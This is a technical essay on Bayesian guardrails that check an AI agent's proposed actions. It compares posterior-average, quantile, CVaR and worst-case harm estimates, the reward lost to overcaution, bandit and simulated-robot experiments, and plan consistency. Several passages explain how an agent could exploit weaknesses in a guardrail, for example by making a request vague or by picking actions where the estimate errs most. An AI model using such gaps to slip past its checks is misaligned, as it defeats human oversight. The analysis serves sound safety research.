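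A guardrail has less reason than a satellite operator to presume safety when the data are poor, because the agent it checks may influence how clear the data are. Suppose an agent asks to wipe one of a thousand disks, one of which holds the only copy of a hospital's records. If the request names the hospital's disk, every rule gives an estimated harm of 1. If the request is so vague that all the disks are equally likely, the average is 0.001, CVaR at β = 0.05 is 0.02 and the quantile is 0, even if the agent intends to wipe the hospital's disk. The maximum over all the disks is still 1, and the guardrail could refuse the request until the agent names the disk.

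## What the extra caution costs

When a guardrail blocks an action that would have been useful and harmless, the benefit of that action is lost. We can measure this loss as the share of useful actions blocked or as the reward the agent fails to earn. Either figure means little without the level of safety achieved, because a guardrail that blocks everything is perfectly safe.

In the running example, suppose again that the action is worth 1 and that harm would lose 5, which gives a threshold of 0.2. The posterior average allows the action, but CVaR at β = 0.05 blocks it. If A, B or C is true, blocking gives up a net benefit, with a posterior-weighted total of 0.91. If D or E is true, blocking avoids a net loss, but the posterior-weighted total is only 0.075. So for someone who accepts the posterior, blocking reduces expected value by 0.83. Blocking is worthwhile only if the designers have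 understated the odds of D and E by a factor of at least about 12.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the reward. Each of those features that is on adds 1 to the arm's mean reward, and actual rewards vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees the features but not the vector, so it starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. It tends to choose the arms that look best under its current posterior.

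If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts for 25 actions. The limit is the expected mean reward of the best arm, which works out at about 4.1. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues compare this to a conflict between profit and safety. An agent that chose the same arm every time could expect these results:

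| Mean reward of the arm | Harm probability per action | Probability of an explosion within 25 actions | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.36 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.97 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 6 |

Some caution increases the total reward here. Moving from an arm with a mean of 3 to one with a mean of 2 nearly doubles it, because the agent survives longer. Moving on to an arm with a mean of 1 cuts the probability of an explosion from 36 to 2 per cent, but also reduces the reward by about 40 per cent.

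Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds. One used the posterior average, one the plausible-set maximum, and one the prediction of the hypothesis with the largest w × h. The fourth used the true vector, which a real guardrail would not know. If a guardrail rejected all ten arms, the episode ended.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the threshold was low enough. It had many at 0.1, as expected from the table, because that threshold allows arms with a mean of 2. The posterior average had no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

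The results for the plausible-set maximum depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but at a threshold of 0.1 and high α, so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, explosions were rare and the agent earned little, even at the higher thresholds, because the guardrail's estimates tended to exceed the true probability of harm. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as conservative.

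At moderate values of α, the plausible-set maximum performed much like the posterior average. In some settings it had more explosions and less reward, and in others the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the maximum at these values, and its guarantee does not apply there. But the set-up favours the average, because each episode draws the true vector from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, which makes the average correct over many episodes. The results therefore could not show any protection against a wrong prior, which is a large part of the case for the more cautious rules.

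A 95 per cent guarantee in this problem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that setting, all 1,024 vectors start in the plausible set and drop out slowly. If a false vector's mean reward for an arm is off by 1, each use of that arm divides the false vector's weight relative to the true one by about 1.65 on average. Starting from equal weights, the ratio takes about 20 uses to fall to 0.00005, and an episode allows only 25 uses in total. If a vector is wrong only about arms the agent has not tried, its weight relative to the true one does not fall at all. The guardrail can therefore block the actions that would have provided evidence of their own safety. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help to limit this overcaution.

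### The first step of the bandit under other rules

Bengio and colleagues did not test a quantile or CVaR guardrail. For the first action of an episode, though, one can work out what these rules would do. All the vectors are equally probable at that point, so each active feature pays with probability one half, and the estimates depend only on how many features the arm has on:

| Active features | Posterior average | Quantile, β = 0.05 | CVaR, β = 0.05 | Maximum over all vectors |
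|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.146 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the average allows arms with up to four active features, while the quantile, CVaR and the overall maximum allow at most two. Few arms have two or fewer active features, so under any of these three rules the guardrail would reject all ten arms at the start of 57 per cent of episodes, compared with 1 per cent under the average. Raising β to 0.25 would reduce the figure for the quantile and CVaR to 15 per cent.

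The plausible-set maximum behaves oddly at this stage because all 1,024 vectors are equally probable. At α = 0.10 the set contains exactly ten of them, and the tie-breaking procedure determines which ten.

Comparing the rules at a single threshold makes the cautious ones look worse than they are. In the table, no rule gives a lower estimate to an arm with more active features. The average with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore reject the same arms as CVaR with a threshold of 0.1 and earn the same reward. The choice of rule matters once the agent knows some arms better than others, because CVaR and the average can then rank the arms differently. A fair test would adjust each rule's threshold until the explosion rates were equal, then compare the rewards.

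### Margins in standard deviations

When the posterior is roughly normal, each rule adds a fixed number of standard deviations to the average as a margin. The cost of a larger margin is that the guardrail needs more evidence before it approves a safe action. Suppose the true probability of harm is somewhat below the threshold. The guardrail will usually approve the action only when the margin is smaller than the gap between them. Since the standard deviation halves when the amount of data quadruples, the data required grow with the square of the margin:

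| Rule | Margin | Data needed, relative to the quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, β = 0.05 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Maximum over a 95% region, 1 parameter | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| CVaR, β = 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.6 |
| EVaR, β = 0.05 | 2.45 | 2.2 |
| Maximum over a 95% region, 10 parameters | 4.28 | 6.8 |
| Maximum over a 95% region, 100 parameters | 11.2 | 46 |

The margins of the quantile, CVaR and EVaR differ because all three use the same β. If the posterior is normal, CVaR with β of about 0.125 and EVaR with β of about 0.26 have the same margin as the quantile at 0.05, so a designer who wants 95 per cent coverage of a single action can get it with the same margin from any of them. The higher margins at equal β protect the designer in case the posterior is not normal and a few improbable hypotheses predict disaster.

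The figures for the maximum assume that the harm prediction is a linear function of the model's parameters and that the guardrail takes the highest prediction over an ellipsoid containing 95 per cent of the posterior. Rescaling the parameters can turn the posterior into a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the ellipsoid into a ball. The squared distance from the centre is then the sum of d squared normal variables, where d is the number of parameters. Its average is d, so most of the cloud lies roughly √d from the centre, and a ball containing 95 per cent of it must reach a little farther. The harm prediction increases in only one direction, so its maximum over the ball is at the edge in that direction. With ten parameters, the edge is 4.28 standard deviations from the centre.

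The true parameters may well be that far from the centre, but they are unlikely to be that far in the one direction that makes this action more harmful. With ten parameters, the probability that the true harm exceeds the estimate is about one in 100,000. A designer who asked for a probability of one in twenty gets far more protection than requested, at least for this action.

### Credible regions and quantile guarantees

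Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calculates how much larger such regions are than they need to be. A decision must satisfy a constraint that depends on unknown parameters. The designer picks a set of parameter values and accepts a decision only if it satisfies the constraint for every value in the set. Gupta requires each accepted decision to have a posterior probability of at most ε of violating the constraint. For a guardrail, this means the posterior quantile of harm at β = ε must not exceed the threshold for any approved action.

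A region that contains 1 − ε of the posterior always meets this requirement, but a much smaller set can also meet it. Gupta proves that, as the amount of data grows, the smallest convex set that meets it is essentially an ellipsoid with a radius of 1.64 standard deviations when ε = 0.05. The region that contains 95 per cent of the posterior is 1.70 times as wide with three parameters, 2.02 times with five, 2.60 times with ten and 3.41 times with twenty.

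With ten parameters, the smaller ellipsoid holds only about 1 per cent of the posterior, yet it can support a 95 per cent guarantee because the true parameters need not be inside it. If an action's predicted harm is below the threshold throughout the ellipsoid, it is also below the threshold for every parameter value on the safe side of a flat boundary that touches the ellipsoid. That side holds 95 per cent of the posterior, nearly all of it outside the ellipsoid.

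With limited data, there may be no smallest set. Gupta shows that one exists only if the quantile is a convex function of the weights that the constraint puts on the parameters. The quantile may not be convex, for the same reason that it may not be subadditive, and then no set of parameter values reproduces it exactly for every action. Gupta therefore constructs larger sets, which exceed the large-sample minimum by at most a constant factor. One uses only the posterior's mean and covariance and works for any posterior shape. For a linear harm prediction at ε = 0.05, its margin is 4.36 standard deviations (the square root of 0.95/0.05), about 2.65 times the minimum, however many parameters there are. The same margin gives 0.54 for the five predictions in the running example, compared with 0.05 for the quantile and 0.50 for CVaR.

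Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, make a similar point about agents that plan without knowing their environment's transition probabilities. Such agents commonly use general inequalities to construct a region around the observed frequencies, then plan for the worst case in that region. The region's width grows with the square root of the number of possible states, and Russel and Petrik call the resulting plans "hopelessly conservative". A Bayesian credible region is an alternative, but they explain that a 95 per cent region is still larger than an agent needs to have 95 per cent confidence in its plan.

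Russel and Petrik's method adapts the sets to the plan. A value function lists how much future reward the agent can expect from each state. If the agent knew the right value function, it could choose a set whose worst case matched the quantile exactly. Because it doesn't, the algorithm starts with a guess, builds small sets that are safe for that guess, and finds the best plan for the worst case within them. It then adds this plan's value function to those for which the sets must be safe, and rebuilds the sets. It stops when the sets are safe for the plan they produce. Russel and Petrik prove that, with the chosen posterior probability, the true return is then at least as high as the estimate, but they do not prove how close the two are.

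### What the larger region buys

The extra width of a credible region provides some protection. When the true parameters are in the region, the guardrail is correct about every action at once, whereas Gupta's guarantee limits the probability of a violation for each approved action separately. Gupta acknowledges that the larger traditional sets offer this additional protection, but argues that many applications may not need it.

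Whether a guardrail needs the extra caution depends on what the agent knows. An agent that has only the guardrail's own data cannot weaken the quantile's guarantee by searching, because its choice reveals nothing new about the parameters. Russel and Petrik's method similarly relies on the data determining which plan the algorithm tests. The plan that is best under the true probabilities depends on those probabilities, which the agent does not know.

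If the agent knows the true parameters and can choose an action sensitive to any combination of them, it can pick the combination in which the guardrail's estimate is farthest from the truth. The error, in standard deviations, is then the full distance between the estimated and true parameters. With ten parameters, this distance is below 4.28 with 95 per cent probability, so the credible region is no larger than it has to be against such an agent.

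If the agent can choose only from a limited list of actions, the guardrail can get the same protection by dividing β equally among them. The probability that at least one action's harm exceeds its quantile is then at most β, so the protection holds even if the agent knows which action that is. At β = 0.05, this takes a margin of 2.81 standard deviations for 20 actions and 3.89 for 1,000, compared with 11.2 for the credible region with 100 parameters. With ten parameters, the region needs a smaller margin than the divided β once the list has more than about 5,300 actions. An AI system that writes its own code or messages has far more options than that, although many of them will have nearly identical effects.

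Gupta's reduction in caution also requires the constraint to be concave in the parameters, which includes the linear case. Suppose instead that harm grows with the squared distance between the true and estimated parameters, as it might if a machine were tuned to the estimates and a departure in any direction damaged it. The 95 per cent quantile of harm then equals the maximum over the 95 per cent region, so using the quantile is no less cautious. Gupta proves more generally that a set which meets the requirement for even one particular convex quadratic function must be about as large as the traditional sets.

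Caution can also improve results when the alternative is to trust a posterior based on little data. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, minimise the worst-case cost over a set of distributions built from the posterior. They report that, in deciding how much stock to order, their method performs more robustly on new data than an existing Bayesian method of the same kind. Their test had no safety constraint, so it did not measure how many safe decisions a cautious check would have blocked.

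### Simulated robots in altered environments

Queeney and Benosman included a safety constraint in their experiments with coherent distortion measures. They trained agents on five simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each episode had 1,000 steps, with a limit of 100 unsafe steps. A step was unsafe if the cart left its permitted range, a joint moved too fast or a joint bent too far, depending on the task.

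Queeney and Benosman trained five agents per task with each method in a fixed environment, then changed the physics in the tests. They varied the length of the pole by up to 25 per cent in either direction, the length of the two-legged robot's torso from a third to five thirds of normal, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to 50 per cent.

To prepare for such changes, Queeney and Benosman's method draws five random variations on each movement that the agent observes in training. Each variation changes every component of the movement by up to 20 per cent. The method ranks the five by how bad their consequences would be, and a Wang transform with η = 0.75 then sets their weights. The worst gets 0.46 instead of 0.20, and the mildest gets 0.06. The method applies this weighting to both rewards and safety costs. For comparison, they also trained agents that gave the five variations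 equal weight.

They compared both versions with three other approaches. Standard safe training ignores uncertainty about the environment. Domain randomization trains the agent in many simulated environments and optimizes its average performance. Adversarial training lets an opponent take over 5 per cent of the time and choose actions that make the agent violate the constraint. The table gives rewards and unsafe steps relative to standard safe training:

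| Training method | Tests that met the safety constraint | Reward | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights on the variations | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

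The comparison here between equal weights and the Wang transform is the closest to one between averaging and a more cautious rule. The transform reduced unsafe steps by about a quarter without reducing the average reward. But most of the improvement over standard training came from considering the variations at all, which raised the share of tests that met the constraint by 23 percentage points. Weighting the bad variations more heavily added another six points, which is suggestive at best with only five agents per task.

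The Wang transform's caution reduced its reward relative to domain randomization, which earned about 6 per cent more when it varied the same parameter as the tests. Adversarial training was about as safe as the Wang transform overall and earned slightly less. It did well on safety with the four-legged robot, but the Wang transform was safer on the other three tasks. Adversarial training also requires an opponent to cause unsafe behaviour during training, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

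Domain randomization was hardly better than standard training when it varied the wrong parameter, such as the mass of the pole instead of its length. A guardrail would fail in a similar way if all its hypotheses left out the same danger.

These results are only indirect evidence about rules for combining harm estimates across a posterior. Queeney and Benosman chose the distribution over environments themselves instead of deriving it from data with Bayes' rule. They treat the uncertainty as irreducible, so their agents remain equally cautious however much they learn. With a posterior, the margin of caution would shrink as data accumulated, and most of the lost reward would come early on. Their method also changes how an agent behaves instead of blocking its actions. An agent that learns to avoid danger can look for another way to earn the reward, whereas in the bandit experiment a guardrail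 that rejected every arm ended the episode.

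## Computing the estimates and applying them over many steps

Anyone can calculate every rule's estimate by hand for five hypotheses with known weights. With a large model, a guardrail would instead have to apply the rule to K random draws from the posterior, giving each a weight of 1/K.

### How many samples the rules need

The probability that K independent samples all miss a hypothesis of weight w is (1 − w)ᴷ, which is about e^(−wK) when w is small. This falls to 0.05 when wK is about 3, so it takes about 3/w samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the hypothesis at least once. For E in the running example, that is about 300 samples. Under the all-times guarantee at δ = 0.05, the posterior weight of a true hypothesis that started at 0.001 could fall as low as 0.00005, and finding it would then take about 60,000 samples.

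One sighting is enough for the maximum, but the other rules also need to know how much weight the hypothesis has. If the harm predictions are roughly normal, the sampling errors of the quantile and CVaR compare with the average's as follows:

| Tail mass (β) | Error of the quantile (average = 1) | Error of CVaR (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
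| 0.001 | 9.4 | 12.0 |

The errors grow because only about βK of the K samples fall in the tail. Estimating CVaR at β = 0.001 as accurately as the average takes about 144 (12²) times as many samples.

In the running example, 1,000 samples estimate the average, 0.033, with a standard error of 0.004. For CVaR, the standard error is 0.034 at β = 0.10, where the true value is 0.275, and 0.08 at β = 0.02, where the true value is 0.65. The estimated quantile at β = 0.02 is exactly 0.40 more than 99 per cent of the time. But at β = 0.05, the combined weight of D and E, the estimate is 0.05 slightly more than half the time and 0.40 otherwise, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

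Some of these errors make the guardrail less cautious. The highest prediction in a sample cannot exceed the highest in the posterior. CVaR calculated from a sample is also too low on average, because it is the minimum over t of a noisy curve, and such a minimum tends to be too low for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. When β = 1/K, the sample CVaR is the highest of the K predictions, which on average can be as little as 63 per cent of the true CVaR. A designer who lowers β without drawing more samples therefore gets less extra caution than the new β suggests.

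Each harm prediction may also require simulation. Cakmak, Wu and Zhou (2020) point out in *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* that an estimate with n hypotheses and m simulated outcomes for each takes n × m simulations. For the average, m can be 1, because the simulation noise cancels out across hypotheses. But the noise affects CVaR in the same way as disagreement between hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of 0.033, and the designer simulates ten outcomes for each. About 4 per cent of the hypotheses will show two or more harms by chance, and CVaR at β = 0.05 will be about 0.19. With one simulation per hypothesis, CVaR will be 0.66, the same as if the designer had applied it to the outcome.

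Bengio and colleagues remark that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, whether by random sampling or by amortisation, which means training a network in advance to do the inference. One reason is that whether a hypothesis belongs to the set depends on the total weight of all heavier hypotheses. A designer can calculate the relative weights of sampled hypotheses, but that total also includes heavier hypotheses that the sample missed.

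One of their open problems is how to find a hypothesis that is both plausible and alarming quickly enough to check an action before it happens. They suggest sampling at a low "temperature", an old optimisation technique that concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring candidates.

### Training a network to output the estimate

Drawing thousands of samples for every proposed action may be too slow. The designer could instead sample during training and train a network to output the estimate directly. In each training example, the network receives an action and outputs a number x. The training program draws one hypothesis from the posterior, and a loss function penalises the gap between x and that hypothesis's harm prediction h. Training pushes x towards the value with the lowest average loss, so the loss function determines which rule the network learns.

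Minimizing the squared error, (x − h)², produces the average. To get the quantile, the designer penalizes x by 1 − β for each unit it is too low and by β for each unit it is too high. Raising x slightly then reduces the expected penalty for being too low at a rate of (1 − β) × P(h > x) and increases the expected penalty for being too high at a rate of β × (1 − P(h > x)). The total is lowest when these rates are equal, which happens when P(h > x) = β. Records of whether harm occurred are enough to train the average, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, but the quantile has to be trained on the predictions of sampled hypotheses.

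A quantity is elicitable if, for some loss function, its correct value is the only one that minimises the expected loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that the mean and the quantiles are elicitable but CVaR is not, because it fails a condition that Osband found in 1985. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must have that value too. This is because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted sum of the two expected losses, so a number that minimises both also minimises the sum.

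CVaR fails this condition. Suppose all hypotheses give one action a harm probability of 0.2. For another action, hypotheses with a total weight of 0.02 predict certain harm and the rest predict none. CVaR at β = 0.10 is 0.2 for both actions. Mixing the two distributions of predictions in equal parts gives a CVaR of 0.28, so no loss function can give the correct CVaR for both actions and for the mixture.

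A network can learn CVaR if it also outputs the quantile. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proves that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions, which disproved a conjecture that such combinations generally are not. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers a likely explanation. When t is the quantile, CVaR is the average of t + max(h − t, 0)/β, and a network can learn an average by minimizing squared error. The correct t minimizes this average, so an error in the network's t makes the CVaR estimate higher and therefore more cautious, though the network may still misjudge the average itself.

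The method extends to a mixture of several CVaRs, with one more output for each quantile. Fissler and Ziegel doubt that any number of outputs would be enough for a mixture that includes the worst case. Elicitability matters for testing as well as training. If two networks estimate the average, a designer can rank them by their squared errors on new samples, but CVaR on its own has no comparable score.

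### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Designers often use an ensemble of separately trained networks in place of samples from the posterior. If all the members wrongly give a dangerous action a harm probability of 0.01, then the average, the quantile, CVaR and the maximum are all 0.01, however many members there are.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

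In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, whereas averaging three independent ones would reduce it by 67 per cent. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation could not bring the reduction above 23 per cent.

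When some models share an error and others don't, the choice of rule for combining their answers matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

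A guardrail with 15 equally weighted members could let a lone correct warning have its full effect by using CVaR with β at or below 1/15. But a lone false alarm would have the same effect, and some of the 98.4 per cent must have been lucky guesses. These studies compared whole language models answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about ensembles that estimate harm. Networks that one developer trains on the same data would probably be even more alike.

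### A plan approved today and blocked tomorrow

An agent usually has to plan several actions ahead. If it can choose among ten actions at each of 25 steps, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences, far too many to compare. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by working backwards. It finds the best final action for each state the agent might be in and records the resulting value. It then does the same for the step before, using the recorded values of the states each action can lead to, and continues back to the start. With 1,000 states, this takes 25 × 1,000 × 10 = 250,000 evaluations. The method assumes that the best continuation from a state is the same whether the agent chooses it at the start or on reaching that state.

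CVaR and the quantile can break this condition. Suppose an agent plans to run a harmless diagnostic on a server and to repair the server only if the diagnostic finds a fault. It can repair a fault by restarting the server or by installing a patch. Hypotheses with a total weight of 0.90 predict no fault, and so no repair and no harm. The others are certain that there is a fault:

| Hypothesis | Weight now | Weight after a fault | Harm from restarting | Harm from patching |
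|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| F2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With β = 0.05, the estimates for the two plans before the diagnostic, and for the two repairs after it has found a fault, are:

| Rule | Restart, before | Patch, before | Restart, after | Patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Posterior quantile | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
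| CVaR | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Overall maximum | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The quantile and CVaR both favour the patch before the diagnostic and restarting after it finds a fault. The worst 5 per cent of the posterior at first consists of F2 and part of F1, but after the fault is found it consists only of F2. The average favours the patch both times, because finding the fault multiplies its estimates for both actions by ten.

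The plan already covered the case of a fault, so finding one is not a surprise that would justify changing the plan. Lin and colleagues call a method time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start remains best as information arrives. At a threshold of 0.2, a guardrail that used CVaR would approve the plan to patch and then block the patch when the agent tried to install it. It would also block a restart, leaving the agent with a faulty server and no permitted repair.

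### Which rules allow dynamic programming

Benyamine and colleagues determine which law-invariant rules work with dynamic programming. They apply a risk measure to the expected total reward under each model of the environment. The measure works if a state's value equals the measure applied to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This equation must hold in every problem where uncertainty about different states is independent and the possible models form a convex set (any blend of two possible models is also possible).

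The answer depends on whether the unknown model stays the same. If a new model is drawn at every step, the only monotone, law-invariant rules that work are the worst case, the best case and the average, apart from rules that give every action the same estimate. If one unknown model applies throughout, as with a guardrail's true hypothesis, only the worst case and the best case work. If a continuity condition replaces monotonicity, only the average works in the first setting, and no rule works in the second.

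The average was consistent in the server example but fails when the model is fixed, because the theorem assigns each state a single value, whatever the agent has learned on the way there. Benyamine and colleagues illustrate this with a process that gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With future rewards discounted by half at each step, the average value at the start is 2 ln 2, or 1.39, but the dynamic programming equation gives 1.35. Having continued once is evidence that X is high, which the equation doesn't take into account. Including the posterior in the state solves the problem for the average, but not for CVaR or the quantile, which fail in the server example even though it updates the posterior.

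The proof first shows that dynamic programming requires positive homogeneity, which excludes the entropic risk measure, and additivity for independent quantities, which excludes CVaR. For example, suppose two independent losses each equal 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.05, each has a CVaR of 1, but their sum has a CVaR of 1.05 instead of the 2 that additivity would require, because the two losses rarely occur together.

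For monotone rules, an existing theorem then implies that only weighted mixtures of entropic risk measures are additive in this way. Homogeneity reduces these to mixtures of the worst case, the average and the best case, and a final step leaves only the three unmixed rules.

The theorem is of limited use for a guardrail's worst case because it requires uncertainty about different states to be independent, so that each state can have its own worst model. A guardrail's hypotheses are complete accounts of the world, and if D is true in one state, it is true in all of them. Treating the states as independent would combine the most harmful predictions of different hypotheses, and the estimated harm could exceed what any single hypothesis predicts for the plan.

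Finding the best plan is NP-hard for the quantile in both settings and for the average when the model is fixed, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Fast methods exist for the worst case over a set with the required independence. How hard the problem is for CVaR remains an open question.

### Extra state variables, direct optimisation and nested measures

Benyamine and colleagues point out several ways around their theorem. One is to add a variable to the state that records how much reweighting is still available. In the version by Rigter and colleagues, an imaginary adversary does the reweighting, up to a total factor of 1/β, and whatever part of that factor it uses at one step is unavailable later.

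In the server example, the CVaR of 0.19 comes from a reweighting that raises the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 1. The reweighting can multiply probabilities by at most 20, and this step uses a factor of 10, so a factor of 2 remains after the fault. The tail mass is therefore 0.5 from that point instead of 0.05. At β = 0.5, CVaR is 0.19 for the patch and 0.30 for restarting, so the agent keeps to its plan.

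This consistency makes the guardrail less safe. At a threshold of 0.2, it would now approve the patch, although a hypothesis with a weight of 0.10 gives the patch a 90 per cent chance of causing harm. A designer might reasonably prefer the inconsistent rule, which blocks the patch. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of states that include the agent's history grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rigter and colleagues therefore used an approximate search that concentrates on the most promising branches.

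Another option is to optimise the whole plan directly instead of using dynamic programming, adjusting the plan in small steps that reduce its CVaR or quantile. Cakmak and colleagues derive estimates of which direction to adjust it in, and prove that their algorithms converge, though only to a plan that small changes cannot improve. Each adjustment needs a new set of nested simulations. The best plan may depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, which makes it harder to represent. The plan is also best only when judged from the starting point, so a guardrail that recalculated CVaR later could still block it.

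A nested measure restores consistency by applying the risk measure again at every step. Lin and colleagues take the CVaR, over the current posterior, of the next cost plus the value of later steps, which already includes their CVaRs. In the server example, the patch has a CVaR of 0.90 once there is a fault, so its nested estimate is 0.90 from the start. The agent therefore chooses restarting at the outset and does not switch later.

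Lin and colleagues' method requires the state to include the posterior. They use families of distributions that a few numbers can describe to keep the posterior manageable, and they approximate the values because an exact representation would grow exponentially over time. Queeney and Benosman also used a nested measure to train the simulated robots described in the previous section.

The nested estimate is never below ordinary CVaR at the same β, because it replaces the average at each later step with a CVaR, which is at least as high. This added caution compounds over many steps. Suppose an operation causes harm only if three components all have hidden flaws. The flaws are independent, each has a probability of 0.05, and the agent discovers them one at a time. The probability of harm is 0.000125, and ordinary CVaR at β = 0.05 is 0.0025, but the nested estimate is 1. If the first two components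 turn out to be flawed, the CVaR for the third is 0.05/0.05 = 1, and the same calculation repeats at each earlier step. Ordinary CVaR multiplies the probability of harm by 20 once, while the nested version does so at each of the three steps, for a total factor of 8,000.

A designer could offset the compounding by using a larger tail mass at each step. Limiting the total multiplication to a factor of 20 would require a β of 0.37 at each of three steps, or 0.89 at each of 25. But at β = 0.89, CVaR can multiply a hypothesis's weight by at most 1.13, so a warning about only one of the 25 steps would have little more influence than it would under the posterior average.
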